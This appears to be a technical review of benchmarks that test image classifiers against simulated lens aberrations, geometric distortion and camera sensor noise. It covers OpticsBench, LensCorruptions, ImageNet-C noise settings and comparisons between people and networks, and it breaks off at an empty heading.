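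Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, introduced the test set OpticsBench to find out whether these differences affect classifiers. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection Models*, extended OpticsBench and added LensCorruptions, a set of blurs calculated from the designs of 100 real lenses. Both papers cover only blur, not geometric distortion.

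### From a wavefront to a blurred picture

A perfect lens reshapes the light wave from a distant point into part of a sphere that converges on a single point of the sensor. In a real lens, some parts of the wave run slightly ahead of this sphere and others lag behind. The wavefront error *W* is this lead or lag at each position in the exit pupil, the round opening through which the light appears to leave the lens.

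Zernike polynomials are a standard set of surface shapes over a circle, and adding them up in the right proportions can reproduce any smooth wavefront error. Müller and colleagues write the sum as

$$W_\lambda(\rho,\varphi)=\lambda\sum_{n,m}A_n^m(\lambda)\,Z_n^m(\rho,\varphi)$$

Here ρ is the distance from the centre of the pupil (0 to 1), φ is the angle around it and λ is the wavelength of the light. Each coefficient *A* gives the amount of one shape, in wavelengths. Each shape *Z* is a radial polynomial multiplied by cos *m*φ or sin *m*φ:

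$$R_n^{m}(\rho)=\sum_{s=0}^{(n-m)/2}\frac{(-1)^s\,(n-s)!}{s!\,\big(\tfrac{n+m}{2}-s\big)!\,\big(\tfrac{n-m}{2}-s\big)!}\;\rho^{\,n-2s}$$

For *n* = 2 and *m* = 0, the formula gives 2ρ² − 1, a bowl that runs from −1 at the centre of the pupil to +1 at its edge. This is defocus. A defocus coefficient of 0.5 therefore puts the edge of the wave one full wavelength out of step with the centre. The shapes used in OpticsBench are these:

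| Aberration | Zernike shape | Typical patch of light |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 2ρ² − 1 | Round |
| Astigmatism (two orientations) | ρ² cos 2φ, ρ² sin 2φ | Stretched or cross-shaped |
| Coma (two orientations) | (3ρ³ − 2ρ) cos φ or sin φ | Comet with a tail on one side |
| Spherical aberration | 6ρ⁴ − 6ρ² + 1 | Bright core with a round halo |
| Trefoil (two orientations) | ρ³ cos 3φ, ρ³ sin 3φ | Three-pointed |

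The next step turns the wavefront error into the point spread function (PSF), the patch of light that the lens makes from a single point. Every position in the pupil sends light to every position on the sensor. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other, and waves that arrive half a wavelength apart cancel. A Fourier transform adds up all these contributions at once:

$$h_\lambda(u,v)=\left|\,\mathcal{F}\left\{P(x,y)\;e^{-2\pi i\,W_\lambda(x,y)/\lambda}\right\}\right|^2$$

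*P* is 1 inside the pupil and 0 outside it. Squaring the result converts the wave's height into brightness. The distance from the pupil to the sensor sets only the scale of the pattern.

The last step is a convolution, which replaces each pixel of the photograph with a copy of the PSF, scaled to that pixel's brightness, and adds up the overlapping copies. Müller and colleagues do this separately for red, green and blue, with 25×25-pixel kernels. The values in each kernel sum to one, so it spreads the light without changing the total.

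The separate colour channels matter because glass bends each colour by a different amount. In the lens model behind OpticsBench, the defocus coefficient is 0.33 for red, 0.11 for green and −0.42 for blue, so the three colours never come into focus together. The OpticsBench kernels therefore give a white flower's petals reddish and bluish fringes, while ImageNet-C's disk kernel blurs the flower but leaves it white.

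The benchmark leaves out the simplest Zernike shapes, the tilts, because they only shift the picture. Coma can also shift it slightly. In the original coma kernels, the centre of the light was up to 1.7 pixels from the centre of the kernel. Müller and colleagues found that this offset systematically lowered the scores of object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them, so they recentred the kernels.

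### MTF50, a measure of sharpness

Lens makers describe sharpness with the modulation transfer function (MTF). In a photograph of black and white stripes, broad stripes keep their full contrast, but as the stripes get finer, blur mixes the black with the white until only grey remains. The MTF is the share of contrast that survives at each stripe width. The tester can calculate it by taking the magnitude of the PSF's Fourier transform and scaling it to 1 for the broadest stripes.

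MTF50 is the stripe frequency at which half the contrast is left, so a higher value means a sharper picture. The usual unit is cycles per pixel, where one cycle is a black stripe plus a white one. A sensor can't record more than 0.5 cycles per pixel, because each stripe needs at least one pixel. A good MTF50 is 0.25, which means the contrast has halved for stripes two pixels wide. At 0.0625, it has already halved for stripes eight pixels wide.

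MTF50 is a single point on a curve, and a lens can have a different curve in each direction. An astigmatic lens may render vertical stripes well and horizontal ones badly, while a disk-shaped blur kernel blurs both equally. Two blurs can therefore have the same average MTF50 but remove different details.

### OpticsBench

Comparing blur shapes is only fair if the blurs are equally strong, so Müller and colleagues matched their new kernels to ImageNet-C's disk kernel at each of its five severities. They adjusted the Zernike coefficients in steps of a tenth of a wavelength until each new kernel matched the disk as closely as possible. To judge the match, they compared MTF50 and the area under the MTF curve in four directions, as well as each kernel's effect on two standard test charts, one with a slanted edge and one with randomly scattered disks.

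The result is four corruptions (astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and defocus with spherical aberration), each at five severities. Each severity has two kernels, and the program picks one at random for each image. Applying every corruption at every severity to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images produces a million blurred images, which takes about two hours on a desktop computer with a good graphics card.

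The 2023 paper covers 70 networks, and the 2025 paper covers 72, many with newer weights. For the thirteen networks in the later paper's main table, mean accuracy falls from 76.6% on clean pictures to 42.7% on OpticsBench. The text describes accuracy as "reduced by" 55.7%, but 42.7 is 55.7% *of* 76.6, so the models lose 44.3% of their accuracy. Over the full list, which includes old and very small networks, the mean falls from 73.0% to 36.8%. These figures come from the April 2025 preprint. Müller and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* that October, and anyone quoting the figures should check them there.

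| Network | Clean accuracy | OpticsBench accuracy | Share kept (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 79.3% | 50.1% | 63% |
| ConvNeXt large | 80.7% | 49.9% | 62% |
| ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment | 74.3% | 49.3% | 66% |
| Swin v2 base | 80.3% | 49.0% | 61% |
| ViT large | 76.0% | 48.7% | 64% |
| EfficientNet b3 | 79.3% | 47.6% | 60% |
| EfficientNet b7 | 80.0% | 41.1% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 41.0% | 53% |
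| MobileNet v3 large | 71.7% | 32.3% | 45% |
| AlexNet | 52.9% | 13.8% | 26% |

Larger networks tend to do better, with some exceptions. In the EfficientNet family, accuracy on OpticsBench rises from 35.3% for the smallest version to 47.6% for b3, then drops to 41.1% for b7, the largest. This may be partly because the larger versions enlarge the picture more to fit their input size, so the same blur covers more pixels. Training can matter as much as design. DeepAugment, a method that alters the training pictures, raises a ResNet-50's accuracy by about eight points, to the level of much larger networks.

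The accuracy of an older ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% on clean images to 54.6% at severity 1, 45.3% at severity 2, and 29.8%, 20.6% and 15.6% at severities 3 to 5. The average across severities is 33.2%, compared with about 38% for the 2019 ResNet-50 under ImageNet-C's disk blur. This suggests that the optical kernels are somewhat harder than disks of matching size, although the two tests also differ in how they save images and treat their edges.

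OpticsBench treats everything outside the picture as black, so blurring darkens the edges. A 25-pixel kernel can affect a strip 12 pixels wide on each side, and together these strips cover about a fifth of a 224-pixel picture. When Müller and colleagues repeated the test with mirrored edges, they saw similar patterns but smaller differences between the blur types. Some of the apparent effect of kernel shape therefore comes from the dark border.

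Lens blur makes it especially hard for classifiers to tell similar things apart. Müller and colleagues fine-tuned five networks on Flowers-102 (102 flower species) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Under the OpticsBench blurs, mean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 61.7% on the flowers and from 88.0% to 35.2% on the cars. The training settings differed between the two datasets, which accounts for some of the gap. Even so, the mildest blur alone lowered accuracy on the cars by about 21 points, so good accuracy on broad categories doesn't guarantee good accuracy on tasks that depend on fine detail.

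### Does the disk predict the other blurs?

Testers wouldn't need the extra kernels if networks that handle the disk well also handled coma and astigmatism well. Müller and colleagues checked whether this was so by comparing model rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one ranking reverses the other.

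The correlations with the disk ranking at severity 4 are given below. They exclude the specially trained ResNet-50 models on RobustBench (a public leaderboard of robust networks) and the model that Müller and colleagues trained on optical blurs.

| Corruption | Kendall's τ with disk blur | Share of pairs in the same order (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Astigmatism | 0.34 | 67% |
| Coma | 0.06 | 53% |
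| Defocus and spherical aberration | 0.36 | 68% |
| Trefoil | 0.29 | 65% |

The correlation for coma is not significantly different from zero. When the excluded models are included, all four correlations lie between 0.19 and 0.22. Müller and colleagues conclude that disk blur is only a weak proxy for other blurs, and that no other single blur is much better.

These correlations look too low, given the accuracies in the same paper. The appendix labels nineteen models in order of their accuracy under the disk at severity 4, and separately ranks the best 36 models by average accuracy on OpticsBench. The two orderings have a τ of 0.75 across seventeen of the nineteen models. This excludes two large ViT models whose names differ between the lists, and places MobileNet last because it isn't among the 36. An average over many settings is steadier than one blur at one severity, which explains some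 of the difference but hardly a gap this large. Even clean accuracy has a τ of 0.64 with OpticsBench accuracy among the thirteen models in the main table. The published correlations may contain a calculation error. Müller and colleagues have released their code, so someone could check by recomputing them.

Accuracy under the disk is probably a reasonable guide to which networks cope with blur in general, but it can hide a weakness to one particular blur. Wide ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt large rank close to the large ViT models under the disk, but are more than five points less accurate under astigmatism. The DeepAugment network gains on most of the optical blurs but much less on coma, so an engineer whose lens has pronounced coma should test for it separately.

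### LensCorruptions

OpticsBench isolates one aberration at a time, which helps explain why a classifier fails, but real lenses combine many aberrations that designers balance against each other. LensCorruptions instead starts from complete lens designs.

The designs come from a public database that the optical engineer Daniel Reiley compiled, largely from patents. Müller and colleagues removed faulty entries, duplicates and add-on lenses, which left 718 photographic lenses. Optical design software traced rays through each lens to find the wavefront error and then the PSF, at three wavelengths and five distances from the centre of the picture (0, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the way to the edge of the field of view). At the four off-centre distances, it did this in three directions.

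To convert these patches of light into pixels, they chose a pixel size for each lens so that the finest stripes the sensor can record keep about 20% of their contrast on average. These sizes range from 1 to 20 micrometres with a median of 4.7, which is normal for camera sensors. They then sorted the lenses by average MTF50 and picked 100 at even steps of quality.

With five positions per lens, this gives 500 blurred versions of any test set. Müller and colleagues applied the blurs to ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories and 5,000 validation photographs, and tested twelve networks without retraining them.

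| Network | Clean accuracy | LensCorruptions | OpticsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt large | 83.1% | 73.8% | 54.8% |
| EfficientNet b3 | 83.3% | 72.5% | 52.7% |
| Swin v2 base | 82.9% | 71.8% | 54.9% |
| ViT large | 81.9% | 69.4% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 68.7% | 46.4% |
| EfficientNet b0 | 79.3% | 62.2% | 41.7% |
| MobileNet v3 large | 77.3% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Mean of all twelve | 81.0% | 67.8% | 48.3% |

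The lens designs lower accuracy by 13.2 points on average, while OpticsBench lowers it by 32.7 points on the same photographs. The strong blurs of OpticsBench also change the ranking of the networks. ViT large has the highest accuracy on OpticsBench but ranks sixth on LensCorruptions, where its lower clean accuracy has a larger effect. With 5,000 photographs, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the ranking of networks less than a point apart is unreliable.

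Accuracy averaged over the twelve networks correlates strongly with lens quality as measured by MTF50 (Pearson correlation 0.86, Kendall's τ 0.81). A buyer can therefore use MTF50 to compare lenses without running a classifier. The correlation is weaker for poor lenses, because accuracy with them varies more across the picture. On average, networks lose 10.2 points of accuracy at the centre and another 7.4 towards the edge. The loss at the centre is partly due to a few lenses that are out of focus there.

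Picking lenses at even steps of quality covers the whole range, but it gives rare lenses as much weight as common ones. The 13.2-point average is therefore not an estimate of the loss to expect from a typical camera.

Results from semantic segmentation, a related task in which a network assigns a category to every pixel, suggest that blur from a well-designed lens does much less harm than ImageNet-C's standard disk blur. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested networks on street scenes. They calculated three point spread functions (PSFs) with optical design software and made the blur increase towards the edge of the picture. They measured performance by mean intersection-over-union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each category by their combined area and averages the result over the categories. A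 network built on ResNet-50 scored 76.6% on clean pictures, 74.8% with the calculated lens blur and 56.6% with the disk blur.

Müller and colleagues likewise say that real blurs would usually be smaller than those in OpticsBench, whose kernels they describe as more of an upper limit for a whole picture. But a small object, such as a distant pedestrian, may be only a few dozen pixels tall, and ordinary lens blur can then cover as large a fraction of it as the strongest kernels cover of an ImageNet object.

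### What the lens simulations leave out

Both benchmarks apply one PSF to the entire picture, on the grounds that a 224-pixel photograph can stand for a small piece cut from a much larger sensor image, across which the blur would hardly change. This suits a system that crops objects out of a large frame, but it suits a phone app less well if the app shrinks the whole photograph before classifying it. A blur 10 pixels wide in a picture 4,000 pixels across is only about half a pixel wide after the picture is shrunk to 224 pixels, and the corners will still be blurrier than the centre. Testers should apply the blur at the camera's resolution and then resize the picture exactly as the real system does.

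The pixel size is also an assumption, because ImageNet's web photographs don't come with the sensor data needed to determine it. Halving the pixel size makes the same patch of light twice as many pixels wide. Matching the pixel size to each lens also hides some of the difference between lenses, because a poor lens gets larger pixels and so looks sharper than it would on a fixed sensor. An engineer who already has a sensor should use its actual pixel size.

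Neither benchmark simulates sensor noise, the colour filters or the ISP. In a camera, the lens blurs the light before tone mapping compresses the bright areas, so a lamp or a reflection spreads more visibly than when software blurs the finished file. The ISP may then sharpen the picture, which restores some contrast but amplifies the noise. The simulations also omit flare and scattered light, and they assume that objects are far enough away that distance doesn't affect focus.

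LensCorruptions also uses each lens's nominal design, but manufactured lenses have small errors. In one example, Müller and colleagues moved the second element of a five-element lens, similar to those in cars, sideways by 10 micrometres. Three quarters of the way to the edge of the field, astigmatism and coma increased and the patch of light rotated. Heat and ageing can also change a lens. Two copies of the same camera may therefore produce different images for a classifier, and testing only the nominal design won't detect this difference.

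Lens designs can be generated automatically as well as taken from patents. *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026), a study of software that removes lens blur, uses a program to design large numbers of manufacturable lenses, varying the number of elements, aperture position, field of view and f-number (focal length divided by aperture width). According to the study, these lenses reflect real performance better than random mixtures of Zernike shapes, which may not correspond to any lens that someone would build. The same approach could supply a classifier test with more lenses of a particular type, such as small wide-angle ones.

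### Searching for the worst lens blur

Testing a network on a fixed list of lenses can miss the blur it handles worst. *Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions*, from 2025, describes a method called Adverse Lens Corruption that searches for this blur. Every step from the Zernike coefficients to the classifier's output is a smooth calculation, so the method can compute how a slight change in each coefficient would affect the network's error. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the coefficients repeatedly in the most harmful direction.

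The search is an adversarial attack, but a much more restricted one than usual because it can vary only the shape of a blur, not each pixel independently. It produces a list of familiar aberrations that an optical engineer can compare with a lens design.

A search for the worst-case lens blur needs a limit on the size of the coefficients, since a strong enough blur defeats any classifier. If the limit reflects a real factory's tolerances, the search finds the worst lens that could leave the production line, but if it is much looser, the search may find a lens that nobody would sell. *Parameterized Adverse Lens Corruptions to Probe Model Robustness to Optical Tolerances* (Bäuerle, Müller and colleagues, 2026) connects this kind of test to manufacturing tolerances. The test doesn't measure how often the worst case occurs, so it can't replace averaging results over a realistic set of lenses.

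### Geometric distortion

These lens blurs don't change an object's shape. Müller and colleagues deliberately exclude geometric distortion, which they call an "orthogonal question".

The simplest model of lens distortion moves each point along a line from the centre of the picture:

$$r'=r\,(1+k\,r^2)$$

Here *r* is the point's correct distance from the centre, *r′* is its distance in the distorted picture, and *k* sets the strength. A negative *k* pulls points inward, outer ones more than inner ones, which makes straight lines bow outward. This is called barrel distortion. A positive *k* has the opposite effect, called pincushion distortion. With *k* = −0.2, a point at *r* = 0.5 moves to 0.5 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.475, and a point at *r* = 1 moves to 0.8.

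The distortion changes the shape of objects as well as their position. Along a circle around the centre, the picture shrinks by the factor *r′*/*r*, which is 1 + *kr*². Along the line to the centre, it shrinks by the slope of the formula, 1 + 3*kr*².

| Correct distance *r* | Distorted distance *r′* | Scale around the circle | Scale towards the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.247 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
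| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.666 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A ball near the middle of the picture stays almost round, but at *r* = 1 it becomes an ellipse about half as deep as it is wide. The loss of accuracy should therefore depend heavily on where the object is. Tests on photographs with the main object in the middle, as in much of ImageNet, may understate how much distortion would reduce accuracy on images from a car's camera or a security camera.

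A simulation can go wrong through the scale of *r* or the direction in which the formula is applied. If *r* = 1 is the middle of each side of a square picture, the corners lie at *r* = 1.41. For *k* = −0.2, the distorted radius stops increasing at *r* = 1.29, so the corners fold back over the rest of the picture. Setting *r* = 1 at the corners avoids this. Some programs use the same formula to map the distorted picture to the correct one, so a negative *k* produces pincushion distortion.

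Barrel distortion also leaves an empty border. The tester can fill it with black, which gives the network an unfamiliar frame, or enlarge the picture to cover it, which makes the object in the middle bigger. Moving the pixels also requires interpolation, which blurs the picture slightly. As a control, the tester can shift the undistorted picture by half a pixel with the same interpolation method and measure how much accuracy drops.

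A fisheye lens needs a different model. An ordinary lens places light arriving at an angle θ from its axis at a distance from the image centre proportional to tan θ. This distance grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees, so the lens can't form an image of light arriving at that angle. Many fisheye lenses use a distance roughly proportional to θ. At 60 degrees, that is 1.05 times the focal length instead of 1.73, a reduction of about 40%.

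Kamann and Rother included barrel distortion in their test of street scenes. They used a fourth-degree polynomial to distort both the pictures and the reference labels, so the networks weren't penalized for objects that had merely moved. Six versions of DeepLabv3+ lost 4.8 to 7.6 points, while six networks of other designs lost 30 to 38. GSCNN, the most accurate of the twelve on clean pictures at 80.9%, fell to 42.7% with distortion. All twelve lost more to distortion than to the calculated lens blur. GSCNN lost only 0.6 points to that blur, so good performance under lens blur doesn't imply good performance under distortion. The comparison doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, because the networks differ in many ways.

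These figures can't be carried over to classifiers. A segmentation network has to get the outline of every object right, while a classifier only has to name the main one and might tolerate a bent outline much better. Evidence on classifiers is thin. OpticsBench, LensCorruptions and ImageNet-C don't estimate how much accuracy a classifier loses under barrel distortion, and Kamann and Rother tested segmentation. The work on DarSwin, a transformer designed for wide-angle lenses, uses distorted ImageNet pictures and is a better starting point for classification figures. For a particular camera, the most reliable method is to measure its distortion with a checkerboard, apply the measured curve to labelled test pictures, and report accuracy separately for objects near the centre and near the edge.

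## Testing against sensor noise

How much sensor noise affects a classifier depends on how much light there was and how the camera processed the readings. Most noise tests simplify the effect of light and ignore the processing.

### Counting photons

Suppose a sensor cell records μ photons on average during an exposure. If the photons arrive independently of each other, the count *N* in any single exposure follows a Poisson distribution:

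$$P(N=n)=\frac{\mu^n e^{-\mu}}{n!}$$

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √μ. Dividing the signal by this gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu}}=\sqrt{\mu}$$

With 100 photons, the count typically varies by 10, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 10. The ratio rises to 100 with 10,000 photons, because the count then varies by 100. Raising the ratio tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as much light.

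Read noise is roughly Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, and independent of the shot noise, so the total variance is μ + σ². Read noise is mainly a problem in the shadows. A read noise of 5 electrons lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 100 to 99.9 at 10,000 photons, from 10 to 8.9 at 100 photons, and from 3.2 to 1.7 at 10 photons.

A RAW file stores pixel values instead of photon counts. If each recorded photon adds *g* to the pixel value, the noise-free value is *x* = *g*μ and its variance is

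$$g^2(\mu+\sigma^2)=g\,x+g^2\sigma^2=a\,x+b$$

The Poisson-Gaussian model treats the variance of sensor noise as a linear function of brightness. The slope *a* comes from shot noise and the intercept *b* from read noise. If a photographer halves the light and doubles the gain, the picture is as bright as before, but *a* doubles, so the standard deviation of the shot noise at each brightness is about 1.4 times as large.

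A tester can measure *a* and *b* by photographing an evenly lit grey card at several brightnesses, plotting the variance against the mean and fitting a line. *Learned Nonlocal Feature Matching and Filtering for RAW Image Denoising* (2026) uses such curves to make training data for noise-removal software. For each picture, its program selects a sensor and an ISO setting at random, looks up *a* and *b*, and generates the noise. *SNIC* (2025), which calibrates noise models to real cameras, notes that DNG files already contain one.

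The straight-line noise model doesn't fit every camera. *SNIC* found that Gaussian read noise was not accurate enough for some sensors, and instead used real noise recorded in dark frames (exposures with no light). It also found that iPhone RAW files had already been smoothed by an amount that varied with the picture content, even on plain test surfaces. A line fitted to those files reflects both the sensor's noise and the smoothing.

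### What the ISP does to the noise

*YOND* (2025) explains that RAW noise follows a simple rule because the ISP's nonlinear steps have not yet altered it. Demosaicing is the first step to complicate the noise. The simplest way to estimate a missing green value is to average the four green readings around it. The average has half the noise of a single reading, but its error is correlated with those of neighbouring pixels. For example, two diagonally adjacent estimates share two of their four readings, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5. This correlation turns grain one pixel wide into small blotches.

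Shrinking a picture reduces blotchy noise less than single-pixel grain. Averaging blocks of four pixels halves independent noise, but it reduces green-channel noise by only about 31% after this simple demosaicing. A test that adds independent noise before shrinking the picture therefore understates how much noise reaches the classifier.

Denoising usually comes early, and *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) calls it an important first module of any ISP. A denoiser has to distinguish small differences between neighbouring pixels that are noise from those that are part of the object. In a dark picture the two can be the same size, so strong smoothing removes both. A learned denoiser can distinguish them better based on the pictures it was trained on, but it can still make mistakes.

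The tone curve then changes the noise at each brightness, because it scales small errors in the input by its slope. It brightens the shadows, so it is steep there and amplifies noise, while in the highlights it is flatter and reduces noise. The table below uses the common approximation *y* = *x*^(1/2.2) for a camera that records 1,000 photons at full white and has a read noise of 5 electrons. All values are on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume no denoising.

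| Light, relative to white | Noise in the RAW file | Value in the finished picture | Noise in the finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.26 | 0.020 |
| 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.48 | 0.016 |
| 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.90 | 0.015 |

Noise is strongest in the bright areas of a RAW file, but in the finished picture it is strongest in the dark areas. The effect is greater on phones that brighten the shadows more.

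Independent noise added to a finished photograph of an animal puts fine, even speckle over fur that is still intact underneath, whereas a real photograph taken in a dim room may have soft blotches and little visible fur texture. A network could cope with one kind of image and fail on the other.

### The noise in ImageNet-C

Besides Gaussian and shot noise, ImageNet-C includes impulse noise, which Hendrycks and Dietterich link to bit errors. The settings below come from YAMLE, a library that adapts their released code. Its listed changes concern image size, motion blur and an unrelated function, so its noise formulas for full-size images should match the originals.

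| Severity | Gaussian: standard deviation | Shot: photons at full white | Shot: standard deviation at mid-grey (calculated) | Impulse: share of values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 60 | 0.09 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 25 | 0.14 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12 | 0.20 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.32 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.41 | 27% |

Becker and colleagues measured a PSNR of 22.3 decibels for Gaussian noise at severity 1, which fits these settings. A standard deviation of 0.08 gives 21.9 decibels, and the program then clips values below 0 or above 1, which removes a little of the noise and so raises the PSNR.

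For shot noise, the program multiplies each pixel value *x* by the photon number *c*, draws a Poisson count with that mean and divides it by *c*. Before clipping, the standard deviation is √(*x*/*c*). At mid-grey (*x* = 0.5), that is √(0.5/60) = 0.09 at severity 1 and √(0.5/3) = 0.41 at severity 5. At severity 5, each mid-grey pixel receives 1.5 photons on average, and 22% of the values are zero because no photon arrived. Clipping leaves only four possible values in each colour channel (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) and lowers the standard deviation at mid-grey to about 0.35.

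Even severity 1 implies very little light. If finished pixel values were proportional to light, as the program treats them, it would mean 60 photons from a white surface and 30 from a mid-grey one, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.5 at mid-grey. But with the tone curve above, a mid-grey pixel represents only about 22% as much light as a white one. A camera without denoising would show this much noise at mid-grey if it recorded about 6 photons there and 28 at white.

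Shrinking the image makes the comparison more extreme. When an app reduces a 12-megapixel photograph (4,000 by 3,000 pixels) so that its shorter side is 224 pixels, each final pixel combines the light from roughly 180 sensor cells. Sixty photons per final pixel would then mean one photon for every three cells, and read noise would obscure the picture. ImageNet-C's noise is therefore more plausible in a small crop from a very dark frame than in a whole phone photograph.

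The shot noise in ImageNet-C also varies with brightness in the wrong direction. It almost doubles between finished values of 0.26 and 0.90, while the camera noise in the earlier table falls by about a quarter. Plain Gaussian noise, which is equally strong at every brightness, is closer to the camera noise in this respect.

Impulse noise is less realistic for a modern sensor. The program replaces individual colour values with 0 or 1, so at severity 5 about 61% of pixels have at least one wrong channel. Real sensors have some dead pixels, but the image signal processor normally fills them in.

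### Noise added earlier in the camera

In 2019, Kamann and Rother tried to make the noise more realistic in their test of street-scene segmentation. They added brightness and colour noise in linear colour space, where values are proportional to light, and made dark pixels noisier than bright ones. The network built on ResNet-50 scored 30.9% with this noise, compared with 6.5% for Gaussian, 10.0% for shot and 7.2% for impulse noise, each averaged over the three mildest severities. It scored 76.6% on clean images.

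Kamann and Rother didn't match the strengths of the different kinds of noise, so these scores can't show that brightness-dependent noise is inherently easier. However, of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve networks, 53 rank in the same order under Gaussian noise and under the more realistic noise. Results under Gaussian noise were therefore a fair guide to which network would do better under realistic noise, though they poorly predicted how well it would do.

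*RAW-Adapter* (2025) introduces RAW-Bench, which adds sensor noise, sensor damage, blur, weather and lighting changes to RAW photographs from two existing collections. One version tests object detection and the other segmentation. The benchmark leaves out faults that arise in the ISP, such as wrong white balance and the ghosting that colour denoising can cause. This keeps the sensor's effects separate from the ISP's, but a complete camera test would need to include both.

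In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that convert camera pictures and a written instruction into robot movements. They reversed the usual processing of computer-rendered scenes to get approximate RAW pictures, changed one of five camera factors at a time, and rendered the pictures again. The models tolerated mild noise once the brightness was back to normal, but their success rate fell rapidly from moderate noise onward. Exposure had the largest effect of the five factors. They varied noise independently of the light level to isolate its effect, although the two are linked in a real camera.

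In a second experiment, a robot model, PI-0.5, was tested in different light. With a standard ISP, it succeeded in 96.8% of tasks in normal light, about 60% in low light and 3.6% in extremely low light. Liu and colleagues then kept the same model but replaced the ISP with one that combines six frames to reduce noise and adapts exposure, colour and tone. Success rose to 89.2% in low light and 38.7% in extremely low light. The gains show that two cameras with the same sensor but different ISPs could give very different results, though noise reduction alone doesn't explain the improvement.

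These figures don't measure image classifiers' accuracy, and a robot can fail just because it misjudges a position by a centimetre. Anyone who needs the classification accuracy for a particular camera will probably have to measure it.

The data for such a test are easier to find. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* takes noise profiles from SIDD, a set of smartphone photographs, adds the noise to clean RAW pictures and runs them through a complete ISP. In those profiles, the shot and read noise terms have a simple log-linear relationship, so the ISO setting can serve as a measure of overall noise. *Learning Joint Denoising, Demosaicing, and Compression from the Raw Natural Image Noise Dataset* (2025) offers real pairs of noisy and clean RAW pictures of the same scene, from several sensors. A tester could use such pairs to check whether simulated noise resembles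 real noise.

### People and networks on noisy pictures

In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), Dodge and Karam found that people and networks were about equally accurate on clean pictures, but people were better at recognising noisy and blurred ones. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) found that the accuracy of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 fell rapidly as the noise increased.

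*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) then reported a larger comparison, with twelve types of image change and 82,880 individual answers. Observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further visual processing, and chose one of sixteen everyday categories such as dog, car or chair. Most of the experiments had five or six participants. The networks (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) had the same sixteen choices, and their scores for the ImageNet categories matching each choice were added together.

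This experiment used uniform noise, in which every value within a fixed range is equally likely. People coped with it much better than the networks. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a noise level at which people were still right 50 to 60% of the time, while all the tested networks were close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy picture a bottle, whereas people's answers stayed spread over the categories.

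Geirhos and colleagues converted the pictures to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 30% before adding this noise, so they were not simulating a camera. Success with one kind of noise also does not guarantee success with another. A network they trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, stayed near chance on uniform noise, even though the two look similar to people.

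The gap between networks and humans has since narrowed. The 2023 review reports that networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness across seventeen test sets, and two exceeded it. These results combine many kinds of image change, so they don't show that the networks caught up on noise in particular.

Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with similar images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) searched a large collection of web pictures and easily found examples resembling ImageNet-C's noise and blur. It then introduced six artificial distortions that web pictures are unlikely to contain, such as mosaics of other photographs, and tested nineteen people and 58 vision models on them. The best models matched or beat the best people. None of the six distortions is sensor noise, so the result is stronger evidence about unfamiliar pictures in general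 than about sensor noise. Deliberate training with noise also helps. Rusak et al. trained a ResNet-50 this way, and it reached high accuracy on ImageNet-C.

Vision-language models can also be robust to mild noise. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested ten of them on spatial and physical reasoning problems at four noise levels, and noise changed each model's accuracy far less than accuracy varied between models. But these problems may depend on a few large shapes that remain visible through the noise, while telling two dog breeds apart may depend on details of the fur that noise can obscure.

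People and networks can also be equally accurate but fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures this overlap. It is 1 if two observers get exactly the same pictures wrong and 0 if their errors coincide no more often than chance. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed existing human data that included uniform noise and found that no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. A person checking a network's answers may therefore catch errors that a second network would miss. Xu and colleagues contradict themselves on whether transformers or older convolutional networks are more human-like under mild distortion, so that comparison is unreliable until they correct it.

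They also propose setting the strength of a distortion by its effect on people. Their score is

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here *l̄* is people's mean accuracy after a logit transformation, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), on distorted (*d*) or undistorted (*ud*) pictures, and *s* is the standard deviation for the undistorted ones. Pictures with more negative scores are harder for people. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did no better than chance. A tester can use the same check to drop noise levels at which the picture contains too little information to name the object.

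### Choosing a noise test

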